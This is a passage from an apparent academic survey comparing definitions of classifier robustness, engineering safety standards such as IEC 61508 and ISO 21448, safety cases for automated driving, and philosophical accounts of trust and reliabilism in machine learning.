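The assumption that small changes preserve the true label looks even weaker for text. In a small human check on financial news, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that only 59% of the changes made by its own attack preserved the true label, as did 50% of those made by a rival attack.

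### When the neighbourhood is too small

A handwritten 1 might be a white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the side switches 40 pixels between black and white. This change has an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 size of √40, or about 6.3, but people would still call the image a 1. In the experiments above, changing 26 pixels was typically enough to turn one digit into another, and such a change has an L2 size of at most √26, or about 5.1. Any L2 neighbourhood large enough to include the shifted 1 is therefore also large enough for some changes of class.

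Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program with the distance and one labelled example of each class could label any input correctly by picking the nearest example. Label invariance alone requires much less, only that very close inputs share a label. The proof is a problem for anyone who also wants one distance and one radius to provide coverage.

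One can instead specify the transformations that matter. A rotation changes almost every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes it. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point to methods that apply the norm limit to such parameters rather than to the pixels, which keeps proof possible. For the two-reading classifier at (0.6, 0.5), suppose the only change that matters is dimming, which lowers both readings by the same amount t. The score is 0.3 − t, so the label is provably safe for any dimming below 0.3, three times the L∞ radius. The proof covers only dimming, though. Each transformation also needs a formula, which is easy to write for rotation but only approximate for fog.

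Another option is to use a second network to estimate how similar two images look to people. These perceptual distances may match human vision better than norms do, but Mangal and colleagues argue that they cannot support a certificate. The second network is itself opaque and open to attack, and an adversary could fool both networks at once.

Corruption benchmarks measure accuracy on altered images instead of proving robustness. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), Hendrycks and Dietterich published one in 2019 that applies common corruptions to test images at several levels of severity. These benchmarks cover large changes that no verifier can describe, but they only give an average over a fixed list of corruptions, which doesn't guarantee how a classifier will handle the next image.

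### Whether robustness carries over

Poor coverage would matter less if robustness in a small neighbourhood predicted robustness to fog and new cameras. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that greater L2 robustness does provably increase robustness to random noise, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training roughly doubled the share of labels that stayed the same under strong noise. According to the same survey, however, the usual norms fit many other natural changes badly.

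*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10. Designs that were more accurate under attack also tended to do better on severely corrupted images, except when the corruption was a change of contrast. This correlation across designs does not guarantee that any particular design will do well on corrupted images, although the paper calls it a "robust guarantee". *RAMP* (2024) also reports good results on common corruptions, after training against several norms at once.

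*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies networks trained on data in which an irrelevant feature usually matches the label, for example in 95% of cases, and tested on data in which it does not. Adversarial training can make a network worse on such test data, as earlier work had found, but it can also help. The outcome depends on how often the misleading feature matches the label in training and how easily the features separate the classes. The setup is close to the artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues, where robust training favoured the misleading feature.

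People can still label some heavily altered images accurately. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns, in a configuration chosen because it fooled some networks especially often. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet networks, adversarially trained for an L∞ radius of 4/255, on pictures that lie outside any small neighbourhood of a photograph. They used an image generator to make 1,008 such pictures, each of which two of the networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

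The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one network in each pair matches any given answer. But no network agreed with people clearly more often than the others, which would have happened if one had human-like class boundaries.

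Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 networks that had not been used to make the pictures, all from the public ranking in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often, although 17 networks from the top of one ranking may be too few and too similar to show a modest effect. The result fits how adversarial training works, because the training constrains labels only near the training images and does not control where the boundaries fall elsewhere.

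### Replies from the defenders

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification. On that view, the digit experiments show that some researchers specified too large a radius and need to choose a better one. The definition from Huang and colleagues already allows a different region for every input. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, which is a reason to set radii by class.

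Choosing the right radius for each input still requires knowing where the true label changes. In the example at the start of this section, the right L∞ radius is just under 0.05 at (0.6, 0.5) and just under 0.35 at (0.9, 0.5), but calculating these values requires the true rule, which would make the classifier unnecessary. Using tests with people to set a radius for each class is more practical. For a new input, however, the operator knows only the predicted class, so a wrong prediction could also select the wrong radius.

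Mangal and colleagues offer a theorem in support of norms. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius ε if inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and the true label is constant within ε of every input. They call this assumption mild and cite evidence that real data sets are well separated. But the second condition is label invariance itself, and a gap between the collected images does not establish it. MNIST digits are far enough apart for a network to be certified on 87% of them at a radius of 0.4, yet people relabelled altered digits within that radius.

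Domain experts can also choose the manipulations, as Huang and colleagues proposed and as the satellite study did with noise and drift. When engineers know what goes wrong with their sensors, this is probably the best answer to the coverage problem. Hu and colleagues show how to set the limits by measurement, with tests of when frost stops people from seeing a car. Experts can still leave out a change that causes an accident.

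The most persuasive reply treats robustness within a small neighbourhood as a minimum requirement. Mangal and colleagues argue that a network used where security matters should at least pass this test, not that passing makes it safe. At a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness step, there is little doubt that the label should stay the same. The standard TinyImageNet network in the 2026 verification results labels 41.21% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy at that radius is at most 30.17%. For at least 11% of the test images, some change of at most one brightness step makes a correct label wrong.

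## Safety as freedom from unacceptable harm

A wrong label injures people only through its consequences, such as a car failing to brake or a doctor sending a sick patient home. Safety engineers therefore define safety by the harm that might follow, and consider a label only as far as it contributes to that harm. Their definitions are older than modern neural networks and apply equally to toys, chemical plants and software.

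### Risk that society will tolerate

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects*, defines basic safety terms for people who draft international standards. Its third edition (2014) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if it is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but the third edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

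People accept more risk in some settings than in others, so one product can be safe and another unsafe even when both carry the same risk. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) contrasts motor vehicles, which kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, with commercial aircraft, which kill tens. Tolerance also changes over time. ISO/IEC calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology makes it affordable to lower the risk, so an unchanged pedestrian detector could stop being safe.

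The definition covers misuse that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted. A likely example is a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually brakes in time. The guide also discourages describing things as "safe", because readers take the word as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, a stable decision is better called "locally robust" than "safe".

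IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable systems that protect people. IEC (2004), a guide to the standard, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury" or of damage to people's health, including harm that results indirectly from damage to property or the environment. If a warehouse robot mistakes a stack of crates for empty floor and crushes them with nobody nearby, the damage is harm under Guide 51 but not under IEC 61508, unless the broken crates later hurt someone. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside", so damage to the robot itself would not count.

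Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, a switch must cut the power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. This requirement is the safety function. How reliable it must be depends on how badly the blade could injure a hand and how often people lift the cover. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's brakes is part of a safety function.

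The targets can be extremely strict. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets the lowest target allowed for a single system at one dangerous failure per 100,000 demands if the system rarely has to act, and one per billion hours if it is in constant use. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the first target, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 representative trials without a dangerous failure. A flawless result on 10,000 test images would only support a rate below about 3 in 10,000. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) notes that researchers demonstrated more than three decades ago that testing alone cannot provide this level of assurance.

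Computer scientists who study fault tolerance treat safety as one part of dependability, the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines safety as "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". It lists four other attributes of dependability, including reliability, which is "continuity of correct service".

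Avižienis and colleagues also separate faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error in the system's internal state, and a failure occurs only if the error reaches the service the user receives. They stress that many errors never cause a failure. In a car, the fault might be that the network has learned too little about night scenes, the error might be a wrong label, and the failure might be that the car brakes late. The failure becomes a catastrophe only if someone is in front of the car.

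### A property of the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, software safety researcher Nancy Leveson defines safety as "the absence of accidents", where an accident involves "an unplanned and unacceptable loss". Taken literally, this would make a system safe even if it had avoided accidents only by luck. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has caused no accident if the pedestrian jumps clear. The standards avoid this problem by defining safety in terms of risk. Leveson avoids it in practice by telling engineers to eliminate hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss, whether or not an accident has happened yet.

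Her central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the cars collide even though the brakes worked as designed.

The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows the same thing on a larger scale. The ship left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The open car deck had no dividers to hold back the water. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed safely from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, so the open doors alone did not determine what happened to either ship. Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

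In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she applies this to software. The navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but its reuse in Ariane 5 led to an explosion. A classifier can be reused just as easily. The same network could sort holiday photographs on a phone or trigger the brakes in a car. Its robustness certificates would be valid in both uses, because the network is the same function, but the possible harm would be very different.

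Leveson is also sceptical of formal verification. The hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen all came from requirements that were incorrect, incomplete or unsafe, and proving that the software met those requirements would not have prevented the accidents.

Her record is one expert's experience, and it applies only partly to learned classifiers. Nobody can write down complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian, so a missed pedestrian does not fit neatly under either "bad requirement" or "faulty implementation". She writes that accidents from unsafe control most often happen because the controller has a wrong picture of the situation, as when a driver does not see a pedestrian. In an automated car, the classifier supplies much of that picture, so its misses can lead to the same kind of accident.

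She also rejects the usual way of estimating risk, which is to combine the failure probabilities of the components. In almost every accident she has examined, people had assessed the system's risk and concluded that the accident could not or would not happen. This is a serious warning, but accident reports cover only the systems that had accidents, so we cannot tell from them how many assessments were right. Her objection is strongest for software and human decisions, which do not fail at random as worn-out parts do.

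In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2018) defends the approach of IEC 61508. He complains that a list of "AI safety" features had no connection to harm. He argues that the question is whether a neural network in a particular place in a particular system creates an acceptable risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the engineers must remove the network or reduce the risk in some other way. He mentions an MD-11 airliner that NASA and Boeing flew with neural networks in its controls, so that the engines could steer the aircraft if its control surfaces failed. The experiment succeeded, but Ladkin considers it impossible to show that networks that keep learning in flight meet the very low risk that aviation rules require.

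### Risk, uncertainty and training error

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, adapts a general engineering definition to learned models: "Safety is the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events." An outcome counts as harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a wrong diagnosis can be a safety matter but a badly chosen top story on a news website is not.

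Risk is expected cost, the sum over all outcomes of

probability × cost.

Suppose that on each trip a delivery robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bruising someone, a harm of severity 10, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of breaking someone's leg, a harm of severity 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.001 for each harm, so the broken leg adds as much to the risk as the bruise even though it is a hundred times rarer. The total risk is 0.002 per trip.

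This calculation requires known probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could remedy in principle, though perhaps not in practice. If the robot has never driven on ice, nobody knows how likely it is to hit someone in icy conditions. Some decision theorists express this ignorance as a probability too, but Varshney keeps risk and uncertainty separate.

Ordinary training addresses neither very well. It picks the classifier h that minimises the average loss over m examples,

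(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its true label and L the penalty for the classifier's answer. In the simplest case the penalty is 1 for any wrong label and 0 for a right one.

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 training images show a person lying in the road. One network gets all 10 wrong and everything else right, for an error of 0.01%. Another gets those 10 right but confuses 20 cars with vans, for an error of 0.02%. Training favors the first network because its error is lower, although the second is safer for people on the road. Developers can correct for this if they know which errors are most harmful. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) mentions giving severe errors a larger penalty and including more examples of the dangerous cases.

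Neither method helps with conditions that are missing from the data, because the sum has no term for them. Suppose the two-reading classifier, with score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, was trained only on examples whose second reading was at most 0.6. Another classifier gives the same labels up to x₂ = 0.6 and outputs class 1 for every larger value. Both have the same training error, but at (0.6, 0.9) the first outputs class 0 and the second outputs class 1. Developers cannot use the data to choose between them, so the result depends on the form of function they chose.

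A robustness certificate does not reduce this uncertainty. For readings between 0 and 1, the two-reading classifier has its widest certificate at (1, 0), where the score is 1.6 and no L∞ change smaller than 0.53 alters the label. The certificate is the same even if no training example was near that point. Varshney warns that distance from the decision boundary is "fairly meaningless" in such regions. He recommends that a person examine any input with a rare combination of features, which is possible in a hospital but not in a car in traffic.

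An average error rate can also mislead when a classifier makes only a few decisions. With an error rate of 1%, a million decisions will contain close to 10,000 errors. A clinic that uses the classifier on 20 patients will most likely have no errors, but it has an 18% chance of at least one, which would make its own error rate 5% or more.

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a safety reserve against unknown conditions, similar to the extra strength that engineers build into a bridge. Let θ stand for the conditions, R(h, θ) for the risk of classifier h under them, and R*(θ) for the lowest achievable risk. Developers can then list the possible values of θ and choose h to minimise the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) across the list. This protects against a wrong guess about which of the listed conditions will occur, but not against a condition missing from the list.

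Varshney's definition also differs from the standards in setting no threshold at which a product counts as safe. Under Guide 51, a product is safe once its risk is tolerable. Minimising risk and uncertainty may still leave a product too dangerous to sell, or may require further work on one that society already accepts. Epistemic uncertainty also has no agreed unit, so the definition does not specify how much extra known risk is worth accepting to reduce it.

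### Two classifiers in opposite order

An example with invented numbers shows how much safety as invariance can differ from safety as freedom from harm. Two classifiers label the same 1,000 street images correctly, and then someone applies the same kind of perturbation to every image.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that change | 50 | 5 |
| Kind of change | Between car and van | From pedestrian to background |
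| Cost of each change | 0 | 100 |
| Labels that stay the same | 95% | 99.5% |
| Average cost per image | 0 | 0.5 |

A is worse when measured by invariance because it changes its label ten times as often as B, but B is worse when measured by harm because its five changes cause a total harm of 500, while A's cause none.

The second ranking depends on the penalty assigned to each error. If the penalty for confusing a car with a van were more than 10, A's 50 changes would have a higher total penalty than B's five. There may be no reason to penalize this error in a car that keeps the same distance from cars and vans, but there might be for a tunnel operator who bans vans. The invariance ranking is the same in both cases because it ignores how the label is used.

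Harm also depends on how often the perturbation occurs. The figure of 0.5 assumes that it affects every image. If dirt on the lens produces it in one image out of 1,000, B's average harm from this source falls to 0.0005. A verifier's counterexample does not show how often the perturbation occurs, so converting a count of non-robust images into risk requires more data.

Rare harms are also hard to measure. A lost no pedestrians in 1,000 images, but this gives only 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, or an average cost of up to 0.3. B lost five, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1.6 to 11.6 in 1,000, or an average cost of 0.16 to 1.16. The ranges overlap, so an engineer would want more images of pedestrians before choosing A. The difference in invariance, 50 changes against five, is far clearer.

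The two rankings agree if a verifier checks only whether a perturbation can turn "pedestrian" into "background", which Huang and colleagues define in their survey as targeted robustness. A passes on every image and B fails on five. But someone first has to decide which label changes are dangerous, which requires knowing what the car does with each label.

### Whether safety requires an unchanged label

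Classifier A shows that a system can be safe even though its labels are unstable. Abrecht and colleagues give a similar case from driving. A new kind of road sign requires drivers to stop, and a network misclassifies it as a different sign that also requires them to stop. The car still stops, so the wrong label causes no danger.

Other equipment can also prevent harm after a dangerous error. Winther and Fredriksen distinguish "safe AI" from the safe use of AI. In their example, a car's adaptive cruise control uses a learned image system to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, while a separate collision-avoidance system uses radar or lidar and simple rules. If the image system makes a mistake, the separate system brakes, and the result is an unnecessary stop or a jerky ride, which they count as a problem of reliability rather than safety.

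They also consider a system with no separate protection, in which an older, trusted controller stands ready to replace the learned one. Its engineers have to show that:

- a monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system reaches an unsafe state,
- the old controller can then avoid that state, and
- neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

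None of these claims requires the learned part to be robust. This approach works well for a chemical plant that operators can shut down, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that their examples are simplified. A diagnostic classifier's only protective layer may be a doctor, who may also be relying on the classifier.

Unchanged labels do not guarantee safety either, because they can be wrong. Even correct, stable labels can come too late for the car to stop, and timely labels do not help if the brakes are worn.

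So invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The same is true of wearing a seat belt, since most unbelted journeys end without injury and some belted passengers die. This is a good reason not to call invariance "safety", but it doesn't settle how much invariance contributes to safety in a particular system.

### Robustness inside a safety case

The defenders answer that robustness is one low-level requirement among many, as Huang and colleagues put it in their survey. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) develops this view. Its co-authors include Xiaowei Huang, who led the work that defined safety as an unchanged label. The paper divides the problem into five levels, from a single input to the complete system. It calls for analyzing the whole system as well as the network, because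 examining the network alone may overlook risks that arise from its interaction with everything else.

Engineers usually connect the levels in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A simplified case for a car might make four claims:

1. The risk that the car injures a pedestrian at a crossing is tolerable.
2. The car stops in time if its software reports the pedestrian within half a second.
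3. The software does so often enough in every condition in which the car may drive.
4. Sensor noise and small changes in brightness do not make the classifier lose a pedestrian it would otherwise report.

Robustness certificates are evidence for claim 4, and claim 4 is part of the support for claim 3. Brake tests support claim 2.

How much claim 4 matters depends on the rest of the design. Suppose the camera takes 15 pictures in half a second, and the car starts braking if the classifier labels any one of them "pedestrian". If the classifier misses the pedestrian in 10% of pictures and the misses are independent, it misses all 15 in about one encounter out of 10¹⁵. If low sun causes the misses and affects all 15 pictures alike, it could miss all of them in 10% of encounters. In this invented example, the same miss rate can be negligible or disastrous, depending on whether the misses are independent.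 A real car would need a less sensitive rule, because braking on one label out of 15 would produce many false alarms.

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues proposed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. As Winther and Fredriksen describe it, developers repeat six stages alongside the development of the component and use standard patterns of argument to connect their evidence to their claims. AMLAS covers only the learned component, but Bloomfield and colleagues have published templates for the surrounding system, including cases where the learned part is one of several components.

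Bensalem and colleagues also propose a numerical link to IEC 61508. For every input that the network would label wrongly, they take the probability that it occurs in use. They equate the sum of these probabilities with the standard's probability of failure on demand. This holds only if every wrong label is a system failure, whereas the standard's limit concerns dangerous failures. If the 1,000 perturbed images were typical of use, classifier A would have a failure probability of 5% by the formula but no observed dangerous failures, while B would have 0.5% counting either all errors or only dangerous ones. The sum would have to leave out harmless errors to be comparable with the standard's targets.

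For cars, ISO 21448 provides a way to trace harm back to the network. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, whereas ISO 21448 deals with equipment that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, use its chain of causes:

1. The network has a functional insufficiency, such as a tendency to change its answer after small changes to the image.
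2. A triggering condition occurs, such as a sticker on a stop sign.
3. The network produces an output insufficiency by failing to report the sign.
4. The car behaves hazardously by driving through the junction.

Local robustness concerns the first three steps. Engineers can also break the chain at other steps, for instance by combining the camera with another sensor. The chain ended after step 3 when the network mistook the new stop sign for a different stop sign.

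Abrecht and colleagues list 14 possible sources of a functional insufficiency, which they call safety concerns. These include brittleness, rare objects missing from the data, and changes in the world after training. Their list is for networks that locate objects or label every pixel, but the chain of causes applies equally to a classifier that labels a whole image. They write that the idea of safety concerns inspired ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles.

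Under ISO 21448, carmakers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and must keep monitoring the cars on the road. Neither task has a counterpart in local robustness, where the region is fixed before the check begins.

Deliberate attacks are the clearest reason to keep invariance as a separate requirement. IEC notes that IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a system. A safety case for a camera on a public road would omit this risk if it relied only on the error rate in normal use.

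### From wrong labels to collisions

Researchers had published many attacks that hide real objects, such as stop signs and pedestrians, from a car's object detector before anyone measured how they affected the car's driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports the first such measurement, covering three leading attacks and four popular detectors.

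The researchers tested each attack against a model of the whole driving system rather than the detector alone. Tracking software links detections from one picture to the next, so the car may not lose track of an object that the detector misses in a few pictures. Other software then plans a path and controls the steering and brakes. As the car moves, the camera's view changes, which gives the detector more chances to detect the object from closer up. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful only if it had an effect such as a collision, rather than just causing the detector to miss an object.

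They found limitations in the earlier attacks that keep them from strongly affecting the whole system. They then designed an attack that takes the driving system into account. The finding supports Leveson's view that a component's errors alone do not reveal the danger, since an attack can defeat a detector without causing a crash. It is weaker evidence that cars are safe from such attacks, because a better-informed attacker could correct the flaws in these three particular attack designs.

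Past accidents are another reason not to be reassured when errors cause no harm. In 1994, a China Airlines A300 crashed on its approach to Nagoya, killing 264 people, and the design of the flight control software was one of the factors. Leveson recounts in *Engineering a Safer World* that earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft had led to a modification of the flight computers. But nobody had officially labelled the computer problem a cause of those incidents, so the modification was only recommended. The airline decided to delay it until the computers next needed repair.

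## Trustworthiness as reliable and understandable behaviour

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to convince an authority that it behaves correctly. If the aircraft later does something unexpected, investigators try to find out why. Huang and colleagues base their definition of trustworthiness on this practice, which carmakers follow too. Their survey gives it as a formula:

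Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation.

On this definition, a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and "any of its behaviour can be well explained". The authority certifies a product before it is used, based on the manufacturer's evidence that it meets a set of high-level requirements. Explanation continues while the product is in use. A manual describes the behaviour users should expect, and if the product does something else, investigators can examine the case and write a formal report.

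### From an approved product to a stable label

Most of the survey describes techniques that could support certification and explanation. These techniques cover much less than the approval process for a car or an aircraft.

| Approval of cars and aircraft | Techniques in the survey | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| An authority judges the manufacturer's evidence | Developers can run verification and testing themselves | Independent judgement |
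| The whole product meets high-level requirements | The network has a stated property | The other components, and the harm that errors cause |
| The product behaves correctly | Typically, the label does not change | Whether the label is right |
| It does so in all its intended conditions | The property holds near one given input | All other inputs |
| Manuals and investigations explain its behaviour | A method explains why the network gave an output | What users should expect, and causes outside the network |

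The survey uses local robustness as its main example of a property to verify, though it also discusses limits on a network's outputs and on how fast they change. It excludes attacks and defences from certification because they do not provide clear evidence of assurance.

A classifier that always answers "cat" is robust at every input, and its behaviour is fully explainable in one short sentence. If certification means local robustness, this classifier is as trustworthy as a classifier can be, but an authority that checked whether it could recognise animals would reject it.

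The explanation half of the definition also becomes narrower. A full account of the crash at Nagoya includes the airline's decision to delay a modification to the flight computers, which an account of why the software produced a particular output would leave out.

### Trust is an attitude, trustworthiness a capability

The survey uses "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the model.

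Their definitions use the term "contract" for any stated behaviour that a user expects from a model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if they believe the model can fulfil it and accept vulnerability to what the model does. There is no trust if nothing bad can happen to the person, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

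The contract needs to be explicit because a model can satisfy one contract and violate another. Suppose a credit classifier is right about half of all applicants. If a loan officer learns that it is right about 80% of established customers and 20% of new ones, the officer can rely on it for established customers and ignore it for new ones. The model's accuracy has not changed, but the officer now knows when to expect a correct answer.

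People may distrust a trustworthy classifier or trust an untrustworthy one. For example, doctors might refuse to use an opaque classifier even after their hospital has tested it and found that it reads scans more accurately than any alternative. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't.

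During the California wildfires of 2018, Google relied on air quality ratings from a machine learning model that was badly wrong, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). The model, made by the company BreezoMeter, rated the air "good" and ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. We don't know how many people went outside because of the rating.

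*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes the goal as trust calibrated to what a system can do. Jacovi and colleagues also require that the model's trustworthiness cause the trust, so that changing the model's capability would change the trust. They call such trust warranted. If doctors trust a diagnostic tool because of its polished interface, their trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

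They suggest a test for warranted trust: measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. To apply this test to robustness certificates, we can swap the two labels of the two-reading classifier, which has a certified L∞ radius of 0.1 at (0.6, 0.5). The swap doesn't move the decision boundary, so every certificate remains valid, but a classifier that was right 99% of the time is now right 1% of the time. A doctor who trusted the diagnoses because they came with certificates would trust them just as much after the swap, even though the certificates only warrant trust that the label is stable and not that it is correct.

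Jacovi and colleagues also describe two sources of warranted trust, which correspond roughly to the two halves of the formula. Extrinsic trust comes from observing what a model does, through test sets, records of use or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reaches its decisions and finding that this matches what one considers sound reasoning. A layperson who can follow every step of a simple medical model but doesn't know what sound medical reasoning looks like gains no intrinsic trust in it.

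On this account, the formula confuses whether a classifier is trustworthy with how people can find out. Whether a classifier can meet its contract depends on the classifier and the conditions in which people use it. Certification and explanation are ways to check whether it can. A classifier with neither could be trustworthy, but nobody would have good grounds for believing it. The dispute over the formula is then about what grounds people need, and whether evidence of reliability is enough if they don't understand the classifier.

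### The case for reliability alone

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that reliability is sufficient grounds for believing the results of computer simulations. They start from a sceptical worry about opacity. A computation is opaque to a person who cannot follow and check all the steps that matter to its result. Most scientific computing has too many steps for any human to do this. If justified belief required such checking, scientists would not be justified in believing their own results.

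Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In outline, the argument is:

1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. Some computer simulations are reliable processes.
3. A belief that results from such a simulation is therefore justified, even if nobody can follow its steps.

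Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. You have no such assurance if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck. You can reason this way without knowing how the machine works.

You do need some reason to think that the machine is reliable. Goldman's theory does not demand one, but Durán and Formanek add the requirement because scientists do in fact ask for evidence that their methods work. They name four sources of such evidence:

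- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match measurements,
- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result (and has nothing to do with small input changes),
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods,
- expert knowledge, which they consider the weakest source on its own.

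Each source must itself be reliable, which creates a chain of justification. They acknowledge that they can't say where the chain ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy alone does not make a classifier reliable. The example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to label people "criminal" or "non-criminal" from about 1,850 identity photographs. They reported an AUC of 0.954. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a criminal's photograph, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs.

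Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any accepted body of knowledge about them. Developers can also manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Durán therefore asks for three types of evidence: technical performance, a sound basis in the relevant science, and scrutiny by a wider community, such as attempts to replicate the results.

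The verdict on the face classifier is surely right, but it is a problem for the theory. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that tends to produce true outputs, so measured accuracy is evidence of reliability. Yet the main reason for rejecting this accurate classifier is that no scientific account explains how faces could reveal crimes. Asking for such an account means asking to understand why the task should be possible, which does not require tracing the network's calculations.

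A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment, was successful in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors considered best. This shows that acceptance in one country is poor evidence of how a system will fare in another, although the disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong.

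The espresso argument also assumes that the machine stays the same, but developers often retrain classifiers, which makes them different functions. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) treats a retrained model as a copy and defines four grades of trustworthy copy, according to how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how closely. In its example, a bank retrains a credit model on data from a local branch. The original performs well but discriminates against some groups, so a copy that faithfully reproduced its outputs would discriminate too.

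*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the reliability of a computational process as only a defeasible reason to act on its outputs, one that other evidence can outweigh.

### Medicine without explanations

Medicine shows that people can have good reason to rely on something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

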